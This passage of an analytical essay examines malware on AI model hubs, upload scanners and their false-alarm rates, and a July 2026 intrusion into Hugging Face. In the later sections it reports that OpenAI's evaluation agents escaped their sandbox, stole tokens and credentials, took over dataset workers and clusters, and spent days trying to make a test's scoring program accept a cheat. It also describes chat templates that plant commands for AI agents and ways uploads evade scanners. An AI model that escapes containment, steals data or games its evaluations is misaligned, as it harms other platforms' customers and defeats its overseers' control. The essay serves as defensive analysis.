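5. The newspaper downloads the model and its signature. Its software computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and certificate. It then confirms that the signer is the one the newspaper expected.

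The final comparison is essential because the person behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own identity, and every calculation would have succeeded. Only downloaders who had set the software to accept no signer but OpenAI would have seen a failure. They would have needed to learn OpenAI's signing identity from somewhere other than the fake page.

A valid signature proves that a particular identity signed the files and that they have not changed since. Checking the signature would defeat namespace reuse, because the stranger who registers WelshSpeech cannot log in as a member of the university. It would also expose a thief who had stolen the group's Hugging Face token but not its university password.

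A signature does not prove the model is harmless. The signer may be malicious, or may have trained the model on data that someone else poisoned. A thief who also has the university password can sign as the group.

Signatures also stop being useful when people adapt a model, as they constantly do on Hugging Face. Converting a model to GGUF changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches. In November 2026 an account called Mir2k published a malicious file named Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. The name implies that Alibaba made the model, that someone called Huihui removed its refusals ("abliterated" is slang for this), and that Mir2k converted the result. Downloaders had to take this history on trust. Checking it would require a signed record from each person in the chain, identifying the exact files they started from.

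Companies that publish their own models were the first to adopt signing. Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. Hugging Face does not require uploaders to sign, and the usual Python code for loading a model does not check for a signature. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will also own a far larger catalogue where signing is optional.

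Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that platforms enforce signing. On its own, enforcement would do little against anonymous attackers, who could sign with a free email account. It would work better if Hugging Face also required organisations to register their signing identities, so that loading software could check signatures against them.

### Verified organisations and exact versions

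Hugging Face's verified badge can help visitors tell an official account from an imitation. But software that fetches a model by name does not check for a badge, and a badge gives no protection once someone steals the organisation's access token. Most students and hobbyists have no badge, so its absence is a poor reason to suspect an uploader.

Downloaders can also pin a model to an exact version by its commit hash, which Unit 42 recommends as a defense against namespace reuse. A new owner of the namespace cannot give different files the old hash, so the newspaper's download would fail instead of fetching the stranger's model.

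Pinning also helps when the original uploader makes a file worse. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total. Two belonged to Mir2k, who had hidden a Windows program at the end of each model file, in a part that the software that runs models never reads. The program was for controlling the victim's computer.

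At first the hidden program did nothing. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), Mir2k changed the chat template on 26 November so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. Anyone who had pinned the earlier version would have kept the hidden program but never received that command. Because a download may not have included the command, the word "victims" in Düzgün's title overstates what the download count can show.

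Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. The copy had a different name but the same hash as the malicious original. Platforms could share such hashes and remove identical copies without waiting for a separate complaint about each one.

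Pinning blocks later fixes as well as later attacks, and it doesn't help if the chosen version was already malicious. It also doesn't control what a program fetches from elsewhere. The fake Privacy Filter took its commands from an outside web page, so the attacker could change what it did to a victim's computer without changing any files on Hugging Face.

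## Screening uploads for malicious code

A signature can show who published a file, but finding out what the file does requires inspecting it. On Hugging Face, software does the first inspection.

### What Hugging Face runs on each upload

The ClamAV antivirus scan misses the attacks most specific to AI models. Hugging Face concedes that it "doesn't cover pickle exploits", so a second scanner checks each pickle file's imports against lists of safe and unsafe functions. Hugging Face's security documentation also lists a scan for secrets, the passwords and access tokens that uploaders sometimes leave in their files by mistake. This scan protects the uploader first. If the Welsh university group published its access token in a settings file, a quick warning could let the group cancel the token before a thief used it.

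Outside companies add their own scanners to Hugging Face. Protect AI joined in October 2024 and has since scanned 4 million models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Its product, Guardian, inspects public repositories and covers Keras files as well as pickles, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. Code inside a model file is not always malicious, so to avoid false alarms JFrog's scanner analyses what the code would do, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. VirusTotal (2025) added its results to the site in October 2025, with a link from each flagged file to a full public report.

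Scanners can disagree about the same model. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog does not, and vice versa. A newspaper considering such a model might have to decide which result to believe.

Hugging Face's own labels for pickle files are "safe", "caution" and "unsafe". *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected these labels for popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of 8,859 pickle-based models with a valid result, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". With about a third of these models labelled "caution", people probably learn to ignore the label. Another 685 pickle-based models had no valid result, including one from IBM's Granite family with 2.6 million downloads a month.

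A file that a scanner finds unsafe can still be downloaded, with a warning. Hugging Face says the repository will "appear back as safe" once the owner removes the file, but an owner who uploaded malware on purpose has no reason to remove it.

Someone who never opens the page may not see the warning. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value*, an undated article apparently from 2024, reports that a program could download and load a flagged model, or a dataset in which ClamAV had found a virus, without any notice. The newspaper's one line of Python fetches models this way, so the warning may not reach the people who most need it.

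Large files are another weak point. In July 2026 Hugging Face's documentation described a scan of "every file", but in November Cornelißen reported that the documentation limited the scan to files under 2 gigabytes. A user who had run into the same limit asked on Hugging Face's forum, in a thread titled *ClamAV*, how the company got round it. A model with 9 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so a 2-gigabyte limit would exclude many of the models that people run on their own computers.

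### Kaggle, Ollama and ClawHub

Kaggle documents no comparable scanning. Google may still check uploads there without saying so, but a downloader has no result to consult.

ClawHub blocks uploads that VirusTotal flags, whereas Hugging Face only displays a warning. Blocking is easier for ClawHub because it is much smaller and has fewer wrongly blocked uploads to sort out.

The malicious copy still on Ollama in late November 2026 came from an account called timdedid, the same name used to publish the original on Hugging Face, so even a search for that name would have found it.

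Kaggle's lack of documented scanning does not seem to have attracted more malware. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran their own detector on 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, and none among 30,000 on ModelScope or 10,000 on Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, there would have been about 12 on ModelScope and 4 on Kaggle. Attackers may prefer the site with the most downloaders, or the other two samples may have contained fewer files in formats that can run code.

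### What the scanners have missed

A determined attacker can often get a malicious file past a scanner. The first widely reported evidence of this on Hugging Face came in early 2024, when JFrog flagged roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions when loaded. Hugging Face had detected none of them, according to HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica report. JFrog called only 10 of them "truly malicious" and thought most of the rest were harmless demonstrations. About a fifth of the flagged models opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets someone elsewhere control it, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

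Protect AI's survey from about the same time was larger but measured something different, the number of models using functions that can run arbitrary code. The company found 3,354 among more than 400,000 models, and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. Many may have used those functions for legitimate reasons, so the figure is not a count of missed malware. Most of the 1,347 went unmarked because Hugging Face's scanner did not cover their file format, but the scanner also missed a few pickles that it should have caught. Protect AI was selling a rival scanner when it published these numbers, but Hugging Face adopted that scanner later in 2024, which suggests that it took the criticism seriously.

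Multiple scanners failed to flag the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026. When halaali198 found it, about two days after the uploader last changed the repository, every scanner on the page had returned "No issue" or still showed "Queued". Hugging Face's documentation describes scans as taking up to a few minutes. A much simpler check of the file size would have raised suspicion, because the file was 10 kilobytes and the weights of the model described in the repository's settings should have filled about 300 megabytes.

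The AI agent that JFrog caught on 24 November also avoided a Hugging Face warning on its second attempt, a fake model with no weights. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories, most of which did not contain models. Judging by the names ThreatRoundup lists, two were fake models with password-stealing code, nine were malformed repositories the agent used to test how software would load them, and two were for storing stolen data. An agent that can publish, test and revise a model within hours can keep trying until scanners no longer flag it.

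Two days later Düzgün ran the scan that found five malicious GGUF repositories. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the 3,273,389 repositories scanned held GGUF files. Two of the five malicious models came from Mir2k and had 1,488 and 458 downloads. The other three, identical models from timdedid, had 482 downloads in total. The chat templates in timdedid's models could insert an instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose remains unknown.

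Antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the live files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). However, on 22 November Mir2k had created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected companies to release. Hugging Face could have noticed this warning sign, which a scanner that examines one file at a time cannot detect.

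Düzgün's count of five comes from a scan of GGUF models for hidden programs and poisoned chat templates, so it is not a total for malware on Hugging Face. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models in a much smaller sample of recent uploads in many formats, although they describe only two of them as real-world malware. Düzgün also released a free GGUF scanner with the findings. Cornelißen had not tested the scanner and recommends running it in isolation.

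Some abuse involves no malicious file for a scanner to find. A list of stolen passwords, for example, contains no malicious code for an antivirus program to detect. In April, JFrog documented an attack in which criminals who spread a malicious JavaScript package first used Hugging Face to distribute malware and then stored their victims' stolen data in private datasets there (Satou, 2026, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*).

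### How quickly malicious files come down

Hugging Face tends to act within about a day once somebody finds a malicious repository, as it did with the AI agent's repositories and with the fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer identified. All five GGUF repositories were still online when Düzgün published on 27 November, and Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day.

Finding the files takes longer. The fake Qwen2 model had been up for three days before halaali198 reported it, and the first of the GGUF models for about six days before Düzgün's report. Downloads continued until the files were removed. Düzgün counted 2,428 on 27 November, and Faisal cites an independent check that found 2,807 the next day. Some of the 379 additional downloads may have come from researchers who had read the report.

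Outside researchers found the malware in all of these cases. This may make Hugging Face's own screening look worse than it is, because security companies publicise what they find, while a platform has little reason to announce each file its scanners catch. Hugging Face could show how well its screening works by publishing how many malicious files its scanners find before outsiders do and how long each one stays online.

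### Reading the context or running the model

Many scanners judge a pickle file by the names of the functions it imports. They can miss malicious files and flag harmless ones, because the same function can rebuild part of a model or help an attacker. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the tool behind Hugging Face's pickle labels, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25.1 per cent. They also judged all 21 of the popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" to be harmless. One of these had about 600,000 downloads a month.

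Their own scanner, DITTO, follows the instructions in a pickle file without carrying out the dangerous ones. It records each point where the file would import, call or alter something risky, along with what came before and what happens to the result. A second stage then checks whether the operation makes sense as part of rebuilding a model. For example, looking up a named part of an object could be a normal step in assembling an object-detection model, but it would be much harder to explain if it were used to obtain a function that starts other programs.

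The researchers tested DITTO on 959 harmless real-world models and 92 malicious ones, including known attacks and a new kind they had discovered. Over three runs, it caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. These are excellent results, but the team that built the scanner also assembled the test, and attackers had not yet had time to adapt to the scanner. DITTO also reads only pickle-based files, so it would not have examined the GGUF models that Düzgün found.

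Ali and Case instead run the model and watch what it does. Their detector, ModelShield, works as follows:

1. It identifies the file format and prepares a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model.
2. It loads and runs the model in a separate process with limits on memory, computing time and the number of other processes it can start.
3. It records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to the internet.
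4. It links each request to the loading or running step that caused it, and compares the sequence with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour.

The fourth step matters because ordinary AI software makes thousands of requests while it loads a model. Ali and Case cite an earlier system that watched for suspicious requests without working out where they came from, and 84 per cent of the models it flagged were harmless.

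ModelShield caught all 29 published variants of scanner evasion it was tested on. It also found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face. Of these, ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, detected 29 per cent, PickleScan 56 per cent, Fickling 80 per cent and ModelAudit 93 per cent. This comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 exclude any malicious models that it missed but another tool would have found.

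Running a model also does not reveal malicious code that waits for an input the test does not supply, so ModelShield misses it. It would probably have passed Mir2k's models too, because loading them did not start the hidden program. The model printed a command, and the attack depended on the user running it.

The scanning time looks manageable. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and 90 per cent of scans finished within 35.5 seconds. If each of Hugging Face's 3.27 million models took the median time, one machine would need about 466 days to scan them all, and a hundred machines would need less than five. The total time would be higher in practice because some models take much longer, but Hugging Face would need to scan the whole catalogue only once and could then check just new or changed files.

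### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are extremely rare. Suppose Düzgün found every malicious GGUF repository, so that 5 of the 226,310 are malicious. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the rest would raise about 226 false alarms, and only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

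The table repeats this calculation with the false-alarm rates that Qin and colleagues measured for DITTO and PickleScan. Those rates are for pickle files, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict how either tool would perform on GGUF files. The last column assumes that a specialist spends five hours on each alarm.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours to review all alarms |
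|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% (assumed) | 226 | 2.2% | 1,160 |
| 0.7% (DITTO) | 1,584 | 0.3% | 7,900 |
| 25.1% (PickleScan) | 56,800 | 0.009% | 284,000 |

In DITTO's own test, about 93 per cent of alarms were real, because nearly one model in eleven was malicious. If the error rate stayed the same but only five of 226,310 repositories were malicious, 0.3 per cent of alarms would be real. For half of those alarms to be real, a scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless repository in 45,000.

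Small tests cannot establish a false-alarm rate that low. ModelShield raised no false alarms on a standard set of models that, according to Qin and colleagues, included 252 harmless ones. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless models would have about an 8 per cent chance of flagging none of the 252. The same detector would raise more than 2,200 false alarms on the GGUF repositories.

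At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, automatic removal would take down 226 harmless repositories to stop five malicious ones. This is the best argument for Hugging Face's policy of warning people without automatically removing files. Uploaders already find warnings troublesome. In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone asks how to contest an "unsafe" label on a model from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The reply points to the pickle documentation, which gives an email address for reporting errors.

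But the platform could pause downloads of a flagged file until a person has reviewed it, which is stricter than a warning but less drastic than deletion. At the lowest rate in the table, reviewing the whole GGUF catalogue would take one specialist about seven months, which Hugging Face could probably afford. At PickleScan's rate, it would take 142 people a year. Better scanners therefore make stricter rules practical by leaving few enough alarms for people to review. Hugging Face could start with new accounts, because pausing their files would inconvenience few users, and let established uploaders keep their files online during a review.

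### Whether showing a safety result creates a duty

One could argue that Hugging Face should be responsible for the harm when a safety result it displays is wrong, because it chose to display these results and people rely on them. Similarly, someone who tells a stranger that the ice on a lake is safe takes on a responsibility that a silent passer-by does not have, because the stranger may walk out without testing it.

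People rely on Hugging Face's scans of uploaded models. Cloudsmith, which sells companies a private store for the software they use, offers a rule that rejects any model the scan has not marked "SAFE". Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* presents this as a way to avoid checking every model by hand. A company that used only this rule would block some harmless models that have no scan result, and admit any malicious model wrongly marked as safe.

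Hugging Face could reply that its pickle documentation tells users to check files themselves. This is a fair answer to Cloudsmith's customers, who can read the documentation and run a second scanner. It is less convincing for a reporter who has never heard of pickle and sees "safe" beside a file, because the disclaimer is on a different page and the reporter could not follow its advice.

A more serious problem is that a duty based on reliance would protect only some victims. Suppose two newspapers load the same malicious model. An editor at one saw a clean scan result on the model's page, while the other newspaper's software downloaded the model by name. Only the first relied on the label, but it would be strange if Hugging Face owed a duty to that newspaper and not the other. The platform stored and distributed the file that harmed both, and could have removed it, so a duty based on that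 control would protect them equally.

Making platforms liable for malicious models that their scanners miss could discourage scanning. PickleScan detected about 23 of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models. If a platform had to pay for the misses but would owe nothing if it never scanned, its lawyers might advise it to turn the scanner off, and users would lose the 23 warnings. Kaggle, which has no documented scans, would be in a better legal position than Hugging Face because it had told its users less.

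This objection is a persuasive argument against making a platform pay for every miss, but it does not excuse inaccurate labels. Digregorio and colleagues' two test attacks were marked "Safe" although no scanner supported the format. halaali198 concluded that the scanners could not read the fake Qwen2 model. If so, "No issue" was misleading and "Not scanned" would have been accurate. Correcting such labels takes little work and would not discourage anyone from scanning. Hugging Face could also replace "safe" on pickle files with a description of what it checked, such as "no suspicious imports found".

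Lawmakers or large customers could remove the remaining incentive to stop scanning by expecting basic checks from every large platform. A platform could then no longer avoid a duty by turning off its scanners, because doing so would breach one. ClamAV and PickleScan are free, so even smaller platforms could afford basic checks, although they would still need people to handle the alarms.

On this view, Hugging Face would not be at fault for failing to catch Mir2k's hidden program on the first day if it ran reasonable scans and described the results accurately. It would be at fault if it left the files up after Düzgün's report. Ollama has a weaker excuse for the copy still available on 29 November, because by then anyone could look up the file's hash in a public report.

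## When the platform itself runs uploaded files: the intrusion of July 2026

Removing a malicious file soon after somebody reports it is a fair standard for files that Hugging Face only stores. Files that it opens on its own machines need a stricter standard, because they can start doing damage minutes after the upload, before anybody notices them. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI used such files to break into Hugging Face.

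### Why platforms open strangers' files

Platforms open uploaded files mostly so that their users don't have to. Suppose the Welsh university group also publishes the recordings it used to train its model. The repository includes settings that specify where the data is and how to read it. A worker, one of many background programs on Hugging Face's machines, follows those settings to read the data and prepare the first rows for visitors to browse, and nobody at the company looks at the dataset first.

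Spaces require more trust, because each is a whole program. Running a model to get an answer from it, called inference, also requires more trust if the model is a pickle file. Willison (2026), on his AI blog, quotes Martin Alderson as saying that Hugging Face has "more interfaces than I can count which run untrusted models and code".

These services also protect people, because a reporter who browses a dataset on the website doesn't have to open it on a laptop full of saved passwords. If Hugging Face stopped offering previews, many users would open the same files on computers with weaker defences. It is better for the platform to bear this risk than for its users to, provided that the platform contains it.

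A platform that only stores uploaded files need not know what they contain. When Hugging Face opens a dataset, however, it chooses which computer does so, which passwords that computer holds and which other systems it can contact. Uploaders have no say in these choices, and downloaders cannot see them. The people most at risk are other customers, whose private repositories Hugging Face has promised to protect.

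Under Calabresi's test, the duty to contain what the platform runs clearly belongs to the platform alone, because one change by the platform protects everybody and nobody else can make it. The platform has to assume that some uploaded file will eventually take over the worker that opens it, and set up its systems so that the attacker gains little. This does not require perfect software. The duty applies even if nobody has complained or relied on a safety label.

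### Two warnings in 2024

Researchers had already shown Hugging Face that running uploaded files could put other customers at risk. In April 2024 the security company Wiz reported that it had uploaded a pickle model containing code and asked Hugging Face's inference service to run it. The code ran in a cluster, a group of machines managed together by a program called Kubernetes, which also ran other customers' models. The researchers then obtained temporary credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which issues them to machines on request. The credentials let the researchers act as the machine and reach secrets belonging to other programs in the cluster. In a separate test, a Space gave them access to a shared store of application images, where they could have replaced other customers' programs.

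Hugging Face said it had fixed the problems. Wiz also recommended blocking uploaded code from reaching the metadata service, and this advice became important again in 2026.

Later in 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that outsiders had read some of the secrets uploaders store there, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*. Hugging Face advised users to replace their keys and tokens. By 2026 the company therefore had good reason to treat every service that runs uploads as a likely entry point for attackers.

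### How the intrusion unfolded

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents, which can use tools and act over many steps, and switched off the safeguards its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. The agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog server that supplied them with software packages.

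The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to the test. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. But an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. They may have taken the files as much for clues to the scoring as for the solutions.

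OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the most detailed account of what happened next. On 10 July, an agent found 14 access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the platform. It confirmed that the accounts could publish files, then posted the tokens on a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory. About 1,200 agents used the board that week, according to Greenblatt.

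Early on 11 July, an agent published a dataset whose settings pointed to files on the worker's machine. The worker opened the files and returned their contents as rows of data, including passwords and keys for Hugging Face's production systems. Nothing in the dataset had run as a program, so a scanner looking for malicious code would have had little to find.

A second kind of dataset did run code. An agent put a program into a setting that the worker treated as a template, or text with blanks for software to fill in. When the worker filled in the blank, the program ran. OpenAI dates the first such command to 16:07 UTC, eleven and a half hours after the worker first leaked its secrets. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of Hugging Face's timeline by Delinea, which sells credential-management software, reports commands running by 10:10.

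The agents then installed a small program on Hugging Face's workers. Every five seconds, the program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands. It ran them and uploaded the results to the same dataset.

From the workers, the agents gained further access mainly by reading credentials that Hugging Face had left accessible. As Wiz had done, they got the machine's credentials from the metadata service and used them to act as the machine. One stored object in the cluster held 136 keys. One of these let outside computers join Hugging Face's private network, and the agents used it to enroll machines 181 times. Another belonged to a connector that Hugging Face used to reach its clusters, and it gave the agents administrator access to two clusters within a second. OpenAI calculates that they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across multiple clusters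 in under 13 hours.

On 13 July the agents downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code. They also proposed a change to one private repository. The proposal set off an automated build, but no one accepted the change and it never reached users. Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' access that day, and the last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC.

### How far it reached

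Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the company's own timeline, based on about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put about 44 per cent of them on 11 July. The total includes the agents' actions on other companies' systems as well as Hugging Face's, and most were failed attempts. Most of the damage came from just 271 actions, or 1.5 per cent, which Delinea attributes to the phases that moved through Hugging Face's internal systems.

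The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets. The two companies' accounts of what else the agents reached overlap but do not match exactly.

| | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test | Two private CyberGym files (16 MB and 731 MB), some rows from private datasets and ten protected rows from an evaluation dataset |
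| Other customer records | Metadata about searches of datasets | Limited results from the dataset service's database |
| Administrator access | Several clusters | One cluster, plus a privileged program in another |
| Source code | A small set of repositories | Four private repositories |

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's statement that these five datasets were the only customer content accessed. OpenAI's list is compatible with that statement because the CyberGym files fit Hugging Face's description and the datasets OpenAI doesn't name may be among the five. But OpenAI doesn't give a total either, so its report does not confirm the figure of five.

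The accounts conflict on how the agents used forged tokens. The agents had stolen a key that Hugging Face used to sign tokens, so they could forge valid ones. According to Delinea, Hugging Face saw the forged tokens used to read only the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI reports that an agent used a forged token to download the 731 MB file from a user's account. Hugging Face may have traced that file another way and included it in the count of five. If it did not, its logs did not show the theft of a large private file, and the count could be too low.

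A count of datasets accessed also leaves out what the agents did with them. One agent copied private rows into a public dataset, where other people could have read them. Another encrypted the 16 MB archive before uploading it in five pieces, so anyone who came across the pieces would have found them unreadable. The owners of the exposed rows have more to worry about than the owner of the archive, although both cases count equally towards the five datasets accessed.

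Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the figure covers only customers' content. Hugging Face's own losses included source code, service credentials and the contents of an internal database that the agents could read. Its account of administrator access is probably more reliable than OpenAI's, because it comes from Hugging Face's own logs and a company has little reason to exaggerate how much access an intruder gained.

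### Who could have prevented it

OpenAI, which California sued over the attack in November, had the most control because it chose the models, the test and the environment. It also had the most warning. By 26 May agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this activity around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

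A second alert followed on 5 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, so OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. But by 7 July the company already knew that its agents had taken over the server separating them from the internet, and it let them reach a rebuilt version of it two days later. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) considers the design itself an ordinary isolation failure, because every supposedly isolated agent could reach the same server with network access.

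The test also encouraged cheating. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's makers have said some may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had a reason to keep them, since an unsolved task may still be solvable. But it could have limited how long agents worked on them, because agents that worked longer were more likely to probe their surroundings.

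JFrog controlled Artifactory's code, but OpenAI ran its own copy and connected it to agents that were trying to break software. JFrog learned of the first flaw on 6 July, and agents escaped through a different one within two days, so JFrog had almost no time to help. Willison points out that the release notes for a later version credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight flaws. That many in one product suggests that JFrog could have tested it more thoroughly, although JFrog may not have had tools as capable as the models that broke it.

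The agents also needed a base on the internet, so they took over a service published by a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The service let anyone run code in the customer's containers without a password. The customer controlled the service and should have foreseen abuse, since anything on the open internet that runs strangers' code will attract some. Requiring a password would have taken almost no effort. But it might only have delayed the agents, because they also sent data through a screenshot service, public paste sites and another company's storage.

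Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the agents had not compromised the platform or its isolation, in a statement that Willison reproduces. The agents had full control of one customer's container but could not get from there into Modal's own systems, whereas at Hugging Face they got from a worker they controlled into the clusters.

The 14 users whose tokens appeared in a public dataset may not have known about the leak, and some may not have caused it. Those who caused it could have prevented it with care, and any of the 14 could have cancelled their token once they knew. But Hugging Face was better placed to deal with all 14 tokens at once, because it issued them, hosted the dataset and already scans uploads for secrets. The tokens still worked on 10 July, so either the scan missed them or it found them and nobody cancelled them. A platform that recognises its own token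 in a public file can cancel it automatically, although this breaks whatever the owner was using it for.

Better token security might not have stopped the attack, because anyone can open a free account and publish a dataset. The stolen tokens let the agents act under other people's names. Hugging Face's terms could make those people answerable to the company for files that OpenAI's agents published. That would be perverse, since OpenAI has admitted running the agents.

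Hugging Face controlled the processing code, the credentials and the alerts. The code's one relevant defence was a list of permitted web addresses, which blocked the agents' first attempts to make a worker contact the metadata service. No similar check covered files on the worker's own machine, so the agents requested those instead.

Hugging Face's handling of credentials was a worse failing. It had shared one connector credential with full administrator rights across its clusters, so, in the company's words, "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". It had also allowed programs on the cluster to start new programs with control over the underlying machine. Hugging Face had chosen these settings for its own systems, and its engineers could have found the problems by reviewing them.

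Several monitoring tools produced signals, and an AI system correctly combined them into evidence of an attack. But the company "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the on-call team", as Delinea quotes it. The attacker ran the first command on a worker at least five and a half hours after the first secrets leaked. If a responder had switched off dataset previews in that time, the loss would probably have been limited to whatever the leaked credentials could open.

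### Whether a zero-day excuses its victim

OpenAI describes the Artifactory flaws as previously unknown, and Hugging Face evidently did not know about the flaws in its workers. Nobody can repair a flaw they do not know about, so it would be unfair to blame either company merely for running flawed software.

The excuse is weak for OpenAI, because it had asked its agents to find unknown flaws. A test of that ability cannot sensibly rely on a single barrier to contain the agents. By 7 July OpenAI also knew that its agents had already exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, so it could have expected them to find another, even if it could not have predicted exactly where.

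The flaw was unknown, which excuses Hugging Face more for the first few minutes of the intrusion than for the following two days. The flaw let the agents read the worker's secrets, but what they could reach with those secrets depended on how Hugging Face had set up its systems. A cautious platform would have given the worker only the access it needed to prepare a preview, and the same flaw would then have exposed much less.

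What happened in parts of Hugging Face's network supports this view. Delinea reports that Hugging Face's cloud permissions blocked every change the agents tried to make and that its systems denied 84 operations against stored credentials and cluster keys. The agents never reached the main database behind the Hub. Hugging Face had restricted these systems in advance, and the restrictions worked even though nobody knew about the flaws in the workers. Delinea has an interest in praising such restrictions because it sells products for them, but the examples come from Hugging Face's records.

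Hugging Face could reply that its mistakes only look obvious in hindsight. Before the attack, its engineers would have had thousands of settings to worry about, most of them harmless by themselves. Delinea similarly argues that each weakness was familiar and survivable, and that attackers used to need weeks to discover which ones could be combined. Agents that make thousands of attempts in a weekend can find the combination with little effort.

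This is a good answer for the shared connector, which was misconfigured without anyone noticing, but a poor one for the metadata service. Wiz had used that service to take on a machine's identity in 2024 and had recommended blocking access to it. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked its workloads from the metadata service across the whole cluster only after the July intrusion. The company may have applied Wiz's advice to the inference service and overlooked the dataset workers, but the warning applied to any machine that opens strangers' files.

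The attackers' skill doesn't excuse either company. Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, argued that a freely available model from 2025, with the right tools, could have escaped a sandbox like OpenAI's and attacked most networks. If he is right, a criminal could have attacked Hugging Face in a similar way, and Hugging Face would not have had OpenAI's security team to help reconstruct the attack.

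OpenAI therefore deserves most of the blame for the attack happening, because it launched the agents and resumed the test after two alerts. Hugging Face deserves much of the blame for how far the agents got beyond the first worker. Blaming one company less does not require blaming the other more, since OpenAI would have been just as careless even if Hugging Face had isolated its workers perfectly.

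### Repairs and the rules behind them

Hugging Face closed the two routes through its dataset workers within days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). More broadly, a dataset should not be able to give instructions to the machine that reads it. Settings should contain only plain values, such as a file name or a language, and a worker should refuse any path that leads outside the repository. Some data formats allow a file to refer to other files elsewhere on the computer, and Hugging Face could decline to preview files in those formats. If the Welsh group's recordings used such a format, visitors would lose the preview but could still download the recordings.

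Closing these routes won't stop an attacker who finds a third, so the platform also needs isolation. A worker that opens a stranger's file should hold no valuable secrets and have only the access to other systems that the preview requires. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, wiped one core cluster, blocked access to the metadata service and tightened its rules on which programs may run in its clusters. OpenAI went further on one point by now requiring untrusted code from its models to run in separate virtual machines, which imitate whole computers and are harder to escape than ordinary containers.

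Hugging Face could do the same for each dataset it opens. If starting a fresh virtual machine added ten seconds per dataset, processing all 1.5 million datasets once would take an extra 174 days of machine time, or less than two days spread across a hundred machines. Previews of new uploads would appear slightly later. Both the delay and the extra computing seem manageable for a company selling for nearly $13 billion.

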